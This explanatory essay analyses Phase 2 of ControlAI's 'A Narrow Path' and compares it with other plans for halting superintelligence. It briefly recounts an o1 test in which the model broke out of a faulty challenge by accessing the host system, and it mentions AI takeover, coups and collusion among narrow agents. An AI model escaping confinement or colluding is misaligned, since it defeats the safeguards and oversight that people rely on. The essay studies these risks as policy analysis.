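# Phase 2 of ControlAI's A Narrow Path: Building Beneficial Transformative AI

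## The three phases and what must hold before the last one

*A Narrow Path* is a plan for avoiding human extinction from artificial intelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published it in October 2024, with its founder Andrea Miotti as lead author. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, governments would stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they would set up international institutions strong enough to keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. In Phase 2, Flourishing, with the ban and the institutions in place, humanity would lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI that stays under human control, and would build it.

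ControlAI is an advocacy group. According to its *About Us*, it drafts bills, runs media campaigns and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States. ControlAI (2026) reported that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. The plan also reads like advocacy. One reader who checked its introduction against the footnotes judged about half the claims adequately supported, and thought this normal for the genre.

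Miotti explained his reasoning in an October 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and possibly smarter than all humans combined. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and he believes that building one now would kill everyone. Many experts think the danger is lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives around 10 percent as a common estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction. Even a 10 percent chance would be a serious argument for a halt, so the case for one does not depend on Miotti's certainty.

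ControlAI uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that is powerful enough to remake the economy and science but remains a tool and falls short of superintelligence. Miotti's example is a version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, extended to most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would far surpass any human in its own domain but would not act in the world as an independent agent. ControlAI cannot yet say where transformative AI ends and superintelligence begins, because there is no science of intelligence. Building that science is the first task of Phase 2.

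### Phase 0: a 20-year halt

What Phase 2 needs from Phase 0 is time. ControlAI would secure it with three prohibitions and a licensing system.

The most important prohibition is on AIs improving AIs, since a system that can improve itself can outgrow every other limit. ControlAI narrowed this rule to "found systems", its term for AI that developers produce by mathematical optimisation, such as large language models, rather than software that people write themselves. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a research meeting or help design chips would stay legal. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* objected that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. That is true, but the rule would only restrict using such systems to improve one another, so it would affect AI companies far more than ordinary users.

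ControlAI would also outlaw AI that can break out of its environment, the machine or network to which its developers confine it. Miotti's example was a test of the o1 model that OpenAI reported in September 2024. OpenAI had set the model a computer-security challenge that turned out to be faulty. The model gained access to the system that hosted the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It crossed one barrier and never left the server, but Miotti still found this alarming because an AI that can escape its confinement makes every other safeguard ineffective.

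The remaining target is unbounded AI. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to show that it lacks specified dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is fairly easy for narrow systems. For example, a network trained only on pictures of tumours, with no means of running code, will not hack computers. Nobody has yet done this for general systems. Miotti thinks it is possible and would leave the method to developers, who might prove that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out on its own.

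The largest systems would need a licence, and regulators would identify them mainly by the computing power (compute) used to train them. ControlAI would also cap the total compute in any one data centre. A government that decided to cheat would then have to smuggle in more chips, and Miotti estimates that it would still need years before it could train a much larger model, which would give other governments time to react.

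Miotti gave two reasons for choosing 20 years. First, he called the number "a forcing function", because it makes planners ask whether each measure would really hold superintelligence off for that long, rather than settle for measures that help somewhat. Second, governments are slow. They would have to create international institutions, pass national safety laws and fund a new science. Such projects usually overrun, and this deadline must not be missed. He thought it possible to finish sooner, but said that people who know how long institutions take to build generally suspect 20 years is too short. He gave no separate estimate for the science, which is a real gap because much of the time is meant for it.

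The halt would allow other AI development to continue. Miotti expected AI to automate most labour during those two decades even without superintelligence, so Phase 2 would begin in a society that AI had already greatly changed.

### Phase 1: inspectors and a joint laboratory

A national ban lasts only while rival countries keep theirs, because a government that sees others racing ahead will ask why it is holding back. Miotti therefore wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body's inspectors would track stocks of AI chips and check that each member licenses developers and enforces the Phase 0 prohibitions. Members would also monitor one another.

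This scheme would control chips much as nuclear agreements control uranium. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, described how few firms make them: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands alone builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images, so inspectors could start with existing methods. Later they might rely on chips with built-in mechanisms that verify whether a training run has a valid licence.

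The other institution of Phase 1 is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a forerunner, the "Multinational AGI Consortium", a year earlier in *Taking control*. Member states would bring the riskiest and potentially most useful AI research into one laboratory, under the kind of security that protects military secrets. Researchers there could go further than the law would allow private companies to go. Once they had proved a system safe, GUARD would share it with the states that had signed the agreement, which could use it on scientific problems or to automate some kinds of work. Certain results would go only to member governments, because even a system that its owners fully control can be used as a weapon. For example, a stronger AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen.

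GUARD is meant to reward states for joining and give them a shared project in place of a race. Miotti also sees it as protection against a concentration of power, since whoever could automate large amounts of labour alone would gain enormous economic and military strength. But all of this depends on AI systems being "proven safe". Phase 2's science is supposed to make that kind of proof possible for powerful general systems, so GUARD could not share its most valuable benefits until part of Phase 2 had succeeded.

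The phases therefore overlap, despite their numbering. In the summary of *A Narrow Path*, Phase 2 starts once the world has prevented rogue superintelligence and has a stable international system. But in the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti counted the scientific foundations among the things to build during the 20-year halt, and he wanted governments to begin measuring AI against human workers at once. Only transformative AI itself has to wait, and even then GUARD, which belongs to Phase 1, would already be working on it.

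### Better algorithms and reluctant states

A commenter on the plan thought its primary weakness was that regulators who monitor large data centres cannot easily block progress in algorithms. Better algorithms let smaller, less visible data centres train equally capable systems. Miotti gave examples of this problem himself. When developers adopted the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, they got large improvements from the same compute. Models like o1 perform better by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

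He replied that compute is only a proxy and that ControlAI does not rely on it alone. The three prohibitions apply whatever method a developer uses. As a fail-safe in the licensing system, regulators would also compare AI systems with remote workers and treat any system that outperformed them as if it had crossed the compute threshold.

This should work for a developer who submits systems for testing. It does much less about one who hides, and it detects a breakthrough only after somebody has made it. By June 2026 Miotti had conceded much of this objection. He wrote that within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips might reduce the resources needed for superintelligence so far that nobody could monitor them. He concluded that governments must act soon. That follows, but it also makes a 20-year halt harder to defend, because the halt would have to hold through the years in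 which monitoring gets harder. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. On paper this closes the gap, but it requires inspectors to police what scientists study.

The objection about incentives predates the current politics. In the 2024 interview, Gus Docker asked why a country like Nigeria should sign if it might grow faster by staying out. In June 2025, Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined the plan's policies at a research sprint on ControlAI's proposals and concluded that states need stronger incentives to join. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* records his findings and a reviewer's remark that Phase 0 in particular lacks such incentives.

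Miotti answered Docker by pointing to GUARD and to the fact that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger Nigeria too. He would also sanction states that break the rules, and he cited as precedents nuclear inspections, the ban on biological weapons, and the rapid prohibition of human cloning in countries as different as the United States, China and Russia. These precedents show that rivals can agree to give up something valuable, but they don't solve the problem that states make their sacrifice in Phase 0 and GUARD only arrives in Phase 1. Until then, the fear of extinction has to be nearly all that motivates them.

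That fear persuades only governments that share it. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every state. If superintelligence cannot be controlled, he is right. But in September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Trump uses the word for AI in general, which makes the remark harder to interpret, but his belief that the race can be won is clear enough. A president who believes this would see a halt as giving up a lead.

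### Where the preconditions stand in December 2026

No treaty bans superintelligence, and AI companies are already using AI to improve AI, the practice ControlAI most wants to forbid. METR (November 2026), an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers accelerate, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based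 this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The practice was still in its early stages in 2024, but a ban would now take away a tool on which at least one leading laboratory depends.

The AI Futures Project (November 2026), the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a good deal. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which comes close to ControlAI's definition of superintelligence. If the forecast is right, governments have about a year to begin a halt. They would then have to maintain it for most of two decades, until 2044 if the plan's twenty years are counted from its publication, with the technology almost within reach. The group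 shortened its timelines sharply in this one update, so its forecast deserves some caution. Still, Miotti's own range in 2024 was three to 15 years, which also starts in 2027.

The main American measure so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A future licensing agency could make good use of such auditors. But these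 terms do not stop anyone from building any AI system, and Miotti and Wasil had already argued in 2023 that voluntary commitments from AI companies were insufficient.

A bill in Congress closely resembles Phase 0. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September 2026, and Food & Water Watch's campaign page, *Congress*, lists it as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. It would ban superintelligence and systems that show warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Roll Call reported that it would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that this department would work with the State Department towards international bans. The Alliance for Secure AI, though sympathetic, withheld its endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach". In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026)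 reported a bill with the same aim in Britain.

Three other American proposals are milder, and none is law. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, somewhat like ControlAI's licensing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any such law would need the signature of a president who has denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

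The United States and China are holding talks on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). None of these agreements limits what either country may build or provides for the inspectors or the shared laboratory of Phase 1.

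## What ControlAI wants built, and the science it demands first

In the summary of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI says that in Phase 2 humanity should develop "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement), safe-by-design AI engineering, and other foundations for transformative AI under human control. Most of the reasoning behind this one-sentence list comes from Miotti's Future of Life Institute interview.

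*A Narrow Path* contrasts AI development with ordinary engineering. Before anyone builds a bridge or a nuclear power plant, its designers can calculate what load or pressure it will withstand and how it will fail. AI developers train a system first, then test it to find out what it can do, and they sometimes discover new abilities a year after release. If superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, a developer who works this way could build one and not know it until too late.

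### Measuring intelligence

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and regards it as a physical phenomenon like any other. People intuitively judge that a mouse has more of it than a flower, and a flower more than a rock. But nobody can say where GPT-4 belongs in this ranking, or how much more or less intelligent it is than a mouse.

Temperature was once in the same state. Miotti says people began by putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot water and comparing how they felt. Proper scales are only a few centuries old, and physicists worked out what thermometers measure even later. This history supports ControlAI's case because it suggests scientists can start measuring intelligence well before they understand it.

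Unlike temperature, though, intelligence may not be one quantity. Because temperature is, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree about which of two rooms is warmer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that the intelligence of AI is not "a single linear quantity". On this view, a system with outstanding general intelligence may still fail at tasks that look trivial, and an excellent score on an IQ test supports no conclusion about other kinds of task. If that is right, AI's intelligence can only be measured by a profile of many scores. Regulators could still work with a profile, for example by setting a separate limit on skill at AI research. But they would have to give up the idea of a single limit on a single scale, which Miotti relies on heavily.

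Miotti would start by measuring AI against remote workers. He thinks little of the benchmarks that AI developers use now. Many are lists of multiple-choice questions, and developers optimise their systems to beat them, sometimes even training on the questions themselves. Scores then approach the maximum, and the benchmark is no longer very informative. Docker mentioned that Dan Hendrycks, who created the widely used MMLU benchmark, was preparing a far harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. Miotti replied that difficulty is the wrong aim, because a test that is hard for AI shows how one AI compares with another. Governments need to know how AI compares with people, such as whether Claude could do 80 or 90 percent of a salesperson's job.

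A grounded benchmark gives AI real tasks, such as paid remote work, and compares its results with people's. Remote workers already receive instructions and deliver results through a computer, so an AI can take on the same assignments. Investigators would record where the AI fails and use those findings to design better tests. Docker suggested that online freelance markets might provide the comparison by themselves once clients began hiring AI instead of people. Miotti wanted governments to formalise it with the help of economists and the national AI safety institutes, though he accepted that the first attempts would be imperfect.

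Miotti chose human performance as the benchmark because people can do AI research. An AI as competent as a person in every area could do it too, and much faster, so more powerful systems would soon follow. He therefore calls general human competence "the danger territory", which is why Phase 0 would use the same test to trigger a warning.

However, the test could give its warning too late. If AI abilities are as uneven as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests, a system might speed up AI research enormously while still failing at routine office work. A score averaged over all remote jobs would hide this. Regulators would need to test AI research separately and give it much more weight than its share of the job market.

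### Predicting abilities before training

Tests only work on a system that already exists. ControlAI also wants developers to predict what a system will be able to do before they build it.

Docker asked why scaling laws are not enough for this. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that relates compute, model size and the amount of training data to the model's average error, usually in predicting the next piece of text. These curves have been very useful to developers for estimating from small runs how low the error of a large run will be. But Miotti pointed out that developers still cannot say at what scale a model will gain a particular skill, such as writing code as well as a given human programmer or persuading people. The laws are also observed patterns with no theory to explain them, so nobody knows when they will stop holding.

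He uses the first atomic bomb as an example of what a theory can do. The bomb's makers worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could at least calculate the risk because they understood nuclear physics. AI developers have no equivalent calculation.

Without a theory, regulators fall back on compute, which Miotti calls a very good proxy and the best one available. Its weakness is that a fixed compute limit permits more powerful systems as algorithms improve. In an invented example, a treaty limits every training run to 10^26 operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year. After one year, a run at the limit achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations at the start. After two years, it achieves what would have taken 9 × 10^26, and after *t* years, 3^*t* × 10^26. Every developer has obeyed the treaty, but the AI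 systems it permits are far more powerful than its drafters intended. To cancel two years of gains, regulators would have to cut the limit to a ninth, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

A treaty can allow for such cuts. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a plan by Anthony Aguirre, an international agency could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable safety guarantees. The agency would still have to find out how fast algorithms were improving, including those that companies kept secret. Even if it knew that effective compute had grown exactly ninefold, it would not know what the new models could do. They might write slightly better prose, or they might be the first to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. This seems to me the best argument for a science of intelligence, and it holds even if superintelligence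 is not close.

### A line with a safety factor

Miotti thinks that if scientists could measure and predict intelligence, there would be a simple way to deal with superintelligence. They would find the level at which AI could overpower people, apply a safety factor, and stop development at the resulting limit.

Engineers routinely use safety factors. If a bridge would collapse under 100 tonnes, a safety factor of four means that it may carry only 25. The spare strength covers calculation mistakes, poor materials and unforeseen loads. Even a good theory needs this margin. Miotti mentioned nuclear explosions far larger than their makers expected, and the best-known case is the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers predicted about 6 megatons and got 15. They had misjudged how one isotope of lithium in the fuel would behave, an error that a safety factor of three would have covered.

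ControlAI favors such a line because everything below it would become available. Society could use as much AI intelligence as is safe, and regulators would no longer have to forbid systems merely because nobody understands them.

A safety factor needs a better scale than Miotti's examples provide. Ranking a rock, a flower and a mouse by intelligence gives only their order. A cautious regulator could stop one step early, but wouldn't know how big that step was. The Celsius scale is better because differences between readings are meaningful, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Engineers can divide a bridge's breaking load by four only because weight has a true zero. A science of intelligence would need a scale with meaningful differences to set a safety margin, and that scale would also need a true zero to set a safety factor.

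Finding the line is harder still because nobody can safely build superintelligences to see where they begin, whereas engineers could learn the strength of steel by breaking pieces of it. Scientists would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and the less they trusted the extrapolation, the larger the safety factor would have to be. With a poor theory, the safe level might fall below systems people already use. Until there is a good theory, general human competence is the only line ControlAI can offer.

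### Specifications and guarantees

Developers can know how capable a system is without knowing what it will do. They currently shape behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Miotti compared this to training an animal you don't understand, with candy for good behaviour and a stick for bad. The trainer learns little about what is going on inside the animal or how it will behave in a new situation.

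ControlAI wants AI that is safe by design, meaning its safety follows from known properties of the design rather than from later tests alone. To build it, developers first need a formal specification, an exact and usually mathematical statement of what the system must and must not do. They then need formal verification, a proof that the system meets the specification under stated assumptions. Miotti said engineers already use such methods for some military helicopter and nuclear software. He admitted the proofs are costly and famously hard, and that a specification for AI would have to rule out forbidden actions in every possible situation.

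He would therefore have researchers start by proving things about a few core components, and only under certain assumptions. For example, they might show that a system with a fixed amount of compute and no internet access cannot do certain kinds of harm. Such a system might still "explode a little bit", as he put it, but it would not take over the world.

These modest guarantees would be worth having, but they hold only while their assumptions are true. If a proof assumes that a system is offline, it no longer applies once an operator connects the system to the internet. The inspectors of Phase 1 would therefore be needed permanently, to check that operators respect the assumptions. Mathematicians also cannot prove that a system has a property until someone has specified that property precisely. A rule against producing any genetic sequence on a given list is easier to specify than a rule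 against helping anyone to hurt people, which depends on what the user intends and what happens afterwards. So the first guarantees will probably cover narrow tools, whose tasks and dangers are easier to list.

Miotti thought this work could go ahead without a general theory of intelligence. He cited a project to build a specification language for AI systems, part of the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He also hoped that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and gave AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, as an early sign. A similar system for proving statements about software could be very powerful and still do nothing else.

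ControlAI would have to reconcile such a tool with its own Phase 0 ban on AIs improving AIs. The tool would come close to breaking that ban if it redesigned a new model to make it easier to verify, though just checking a proof about the model seems harmless.

### Tools that could do most of the work

In its summary, *A Narrow Path* anticipates that the AI this science would permit will bring an end to disease and extreme poverty, virtually limitless energy, longer and healthier lives, and travel through the cosmos. ControlAI was more modest in its advice to the US government. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) recommended "tool" or "narrow" AI for uses ranging from cancer research to economic growth and national security.

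The scientific part of this picture is the most convincing. A stronger AlphaFold could greatly speed up medical research without having to write emails or run a business. Gains in energy are less certain, since a better reactor design still takes years to build and test.

Some useful tools would have to act as well as predict. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describe how developers might keep such agents safe by training an agent on limited data for one task and restricting its actions to that task, such as driving a car or operating the robots in a drug laboratory. A separate AI that takes no actions of its own could predict whether a proposed action might cause harm. The paper also warns that narrow agents could collude. This matters in a world with many such tools, because proving each one safe by itself would not rule out collusion.

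Automating labour is harder to reconcile with this plan, because ControlAI wants AI to be able to do almost any job but does not want a single system that can do almost all of them. Miotti described transformative AI as a tool to automate "anything that we want", yet the remote-worker test is meant to catch any single system that could do so. In its comments to the US government, ControlAI also warned against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can match or exceed humanity at every economically valuable task.

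There are two ways to reconcile these aims. Companies could use many narrow systems, each good at one kind of work. This is safer, but many jobs consist of switching between unrelated tasks and dealing with surprises, which narrow systems do badly. Or developers could build general systems and prove that they lack the dangerous abilities. Miotti believes this is possible in principle, except perhaps for full superintelligence. General systems would make labour much easier to automate, but this approach requires the hardest part of the science to succeed.

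### What remains unsolved, and who would own the machines

Miotti acknowledges that controllable AI would leave some problems unsolved. People could still misuse it, and someone would have to decide how to share the wealth it produced. A rich society could spend its surplus on settling other planets or on making everyone wealthy at once, but it could not do both without limit. No technology could satisfy every want, because only one person can be the best at something. He thinks political leaders should remain human, but he would have people decide through democratic deliberation which other tasks to keep for themselves.

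Miotti also counts concentration of power among the unsolved problems, and it is the one that most threatens the plan. The futurist David Wood focuses on this danger in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a set of notes on his blog, dw2. He broadly agrees with ControlAI. In November 2024 he called for urgent work on the science and metrology of intelligence. He said governments might have to pause all improvements to AI if that work went badly, or might let a single global body work towards superintelligence if it went well.

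In December 2025, Wood argued that once AI can do almost every job better than people, most people will lose their economic value and depend on the goodwill of those who own systems close to AGI. He thinks these owners may have more than enough for everyone, but will put their own security first because each will fear that a rival with a brief technical lead could attack or displace them. Wood does not expect competing owners to keep one another in check, since their rivalry would tempt them to strike first. Nor does he trust moral education, because people who behaved well while gaining power may behave differently when their survival is at stake. He concludes that society has to act before AI reaches this level, while ordinary people still have leverage.

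Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the same worry. It describes how a leader could seize power without human supporters by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Wood's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) reports a similar warning from an expert panel convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel wrote that AGI could create global monopolies over intelligence and industrial production if it stays in the hands of a few countries, companies or elite groups.

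ControlAI's answer is to use the ban to stop private owners from building the most powerful systems, and to have GUARD share the benefits of its own work among member states. This addresses some of Wood's fears, because no company could legally own a superintelligence or a general system that outperformed remote workers. But it also moves a great deal of power to governments. At a webinar Wood chaired in November 2024, an audience member quoted a passage under which the major members of Phase 1's executive board would be permanent and would each have a veto. The questioner feared that this would leave other states economically marginalised. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that governments could agree much faster on a treaty with vetoes, and could follow it with a stronger one. That is a reasonable way to get a treaty signed, but states with vetoes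 could also block the stronger treaty.

Another questioner at the webinar asked whether governments should tackle concentration of power at the same time as the loss of control, because one or two states or people might already rule the world by the end of Phase 0. In the reply Wood published, Whitfield said the phases can overlap but the pause has to come first. In his answer about vetoes, Whitfield also argued that once governments had completed Phase 0, they could stand up to the large technology companies and address concentration of power.

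Whitfield may be right about governments' power, but governments would also have to use it for this purpose. If AI automates most labour during the halt, as Miotti expected, private companies would own much of that AI, and GUARD would share only what it had developed itself. The remote-worker test would stop a company from replacing its staff with one general system, but not from owning hundreds of narrow ones, each below the threshold, that together did most of the work. Governments could tax the profits or take a share in the companies, but ControlAI has left that choice open.

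## Other plans for the period after a halt

Several groups, including ControlAI, have plans for the years in which governments hold superintelligence back. The plans differ on what developers may build during that time, who may build it, and what would end the restriction. Under Phase 2, licensed companies and GUARD would build tools only up to a limit that scientists had established.

### Tools with guarantees

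*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the plan closest to this one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can remain a tool. For example, AlphaFold is highly intelligent at a single task, and a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. Aguirre would let developers build such systems, with stricter rules for those that have more of the properties.

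He calls a system with all three properties AGI. Although he writes of closing the gates to it, his licensing scheme does not forbid it outright. A developer could train one if a national authority approved its safety plan, and could deploy it after guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level. The scheme does firmly prohibit any model that uses more than 10^27 operations in training or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second. The speed limit matters because people may be unable to supervise an AI that works much faster than they do, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

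Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the mean time between failures. An AI developer might have to show that the chance of a system disabling its own off-switch is below one in a million per year. Miotti's safety factor requires a scale of intelligence, but regulators could demand this kind of guarantee without one. Nobody can count cases to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened, so the reason to believe the number would have to come from theory or mathematical proof. Aguirre hopes for proof, but admits that it works today only for short programs and simple properties.

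*Keep the Future Human* would leave most of the building to private companies. Until regulators catch up, it would restrain these companies through liability. Everyone responsible for a highly autonomous, general and capable system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. The chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, also suggests public and non-profit developers, and a state fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Such a fund would help with the concentration of ownership, a problem ControlAI leaves unresolved.

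Aguirre is also more cautious than Miotti about automating labour. He cites economic models in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it can do the whole job. Stopping short of AGI would keep more workers in jobs that AI can only partly do, though he still expects AI to displace many workers.

He endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks its single international developer and categorical bans would take more political will than his scheme. The larger difference is that governments could eventually lift his cap. After a global debate, humanity might then build controllable AGI or even let machines run the world.

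### A halt until alignment has a track record

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would permit much less. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing general models, but developers could hardly make better ones. Officials could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other applications they considered safe from the limit.

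The institute estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 today. If both limits stayed fixed and research continued, the stricter one would add only about six years of delay. The treaty therefore restricts research, though the institute admits that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

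Companies could still train smaller models, but above 10^22 operations they would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would also form the initial executive council, where either could block a higher limit.

The halt has no end date. The institute suggests lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project would have to be ready to build it cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power. According to the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025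 asking for a similar scientific consensus and strong public support.

These conditions are sensible, but the track record would be hard to interpret. The institute itself expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers who had worked for 20 years on weaker systems would have no experience of those problems. So the expert consensus would have to rest on a theory of why methods that work on weak systems will also work on strong ones, and Phase 2 requires a similar theory.

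Some advocates of a long halt doubt that today's researchers could find such a theory, and would first make people more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, has argued for this. Developers would not build stronger general AI in the meantime, and the halt would end when the enhanced researchers knew how to continue safely. A smarter human is at least a more familiar kind of mind than a new AI. But this plan could take longer than ControlAI's halt, because altering embryos looks more feasible than enhancing adults, and a child born in 2030 would be only 14 when the halt ended in 2044.

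### A pause that can tighten or loosen

David Wood made the next step depend on how the science turns out. In November 2024, he compared four policies on his blog, dw2. Governments could urge every developer to be careful, allow only one organisation in the world to work towards superintelligence, pause the specific steps that might lead to it, or pause all improvements to AI's underlying capability.

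Wood would begin by pausing the steps towards superintelligence, with ControlAI's Phase 0 rules as the starting point. He rejects relying on developers to be careful, because one who cuts corners could win the race. A single project would avoid that race, but its superintelligence might still escape or reject the ethical principles its makers tried to give it. He thinks it would be hard to persuade governments to pause all improvements, because they will accept limits only if they believe that "passive" AI can keep getting better and bring them cheap energy, good healthcare and much else. Passive AI answers and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Countries that gave up some of their own AI ambitions would receive a guaranteed share of these gains.

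Wood would switch to the stricter pause if the science goes badly, or to a single global project if it goes well. An advantage of this plan is that he specifies in advance what failure would mean, which ControlAI does not do. But he does not define "well" or "badly", and governments would have strong reasons to disagree about which it was. The stricter pause would also be hardest to introduce when it was needed, because if the science failed, nobody could tell which improvements were safe, and governments would have to give up the growing benefits that had persuaded them to join.

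Wood argues that support for a pause could grow, in answer to the common complaint that no pause can last. Narrow AI could help inspectors, more people would report illegal projects as they came to understand the danger, and passive AI would give everyone less reason to want superintelligence. This is possible, but if the benefits of passive AI disappointed people, they would have more reason to want superintelligence.

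### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario whose end goal is superintelligence but in which the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Thomas Larsen, who worked on it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

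Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it works. The two governments locate almost all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and control where new chips go. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is roughly as capable as the most gifted humans. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment, until people trust AI enough to give it final control over things like nuclear missiles. Elected and party leaders still make policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the trusted AIs asked for that.

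The plan has no equivalent of GUARD. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what values they put into them. Kokotajlo expects this openness to let other firms and countries catch up, so that no company or president would control the only army of AI geniuses.

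The case for moving at this speed is also a case against Phase 2. Alexander thinks the agreement would probably fail if it had to last 50 years. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they were suspended and then expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. A government might also have hidden some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Miotti has conceded that dangerous training runs would also become harder to detect. If these estimates are right, the danger would grow during the second decade of a 20-year halt.

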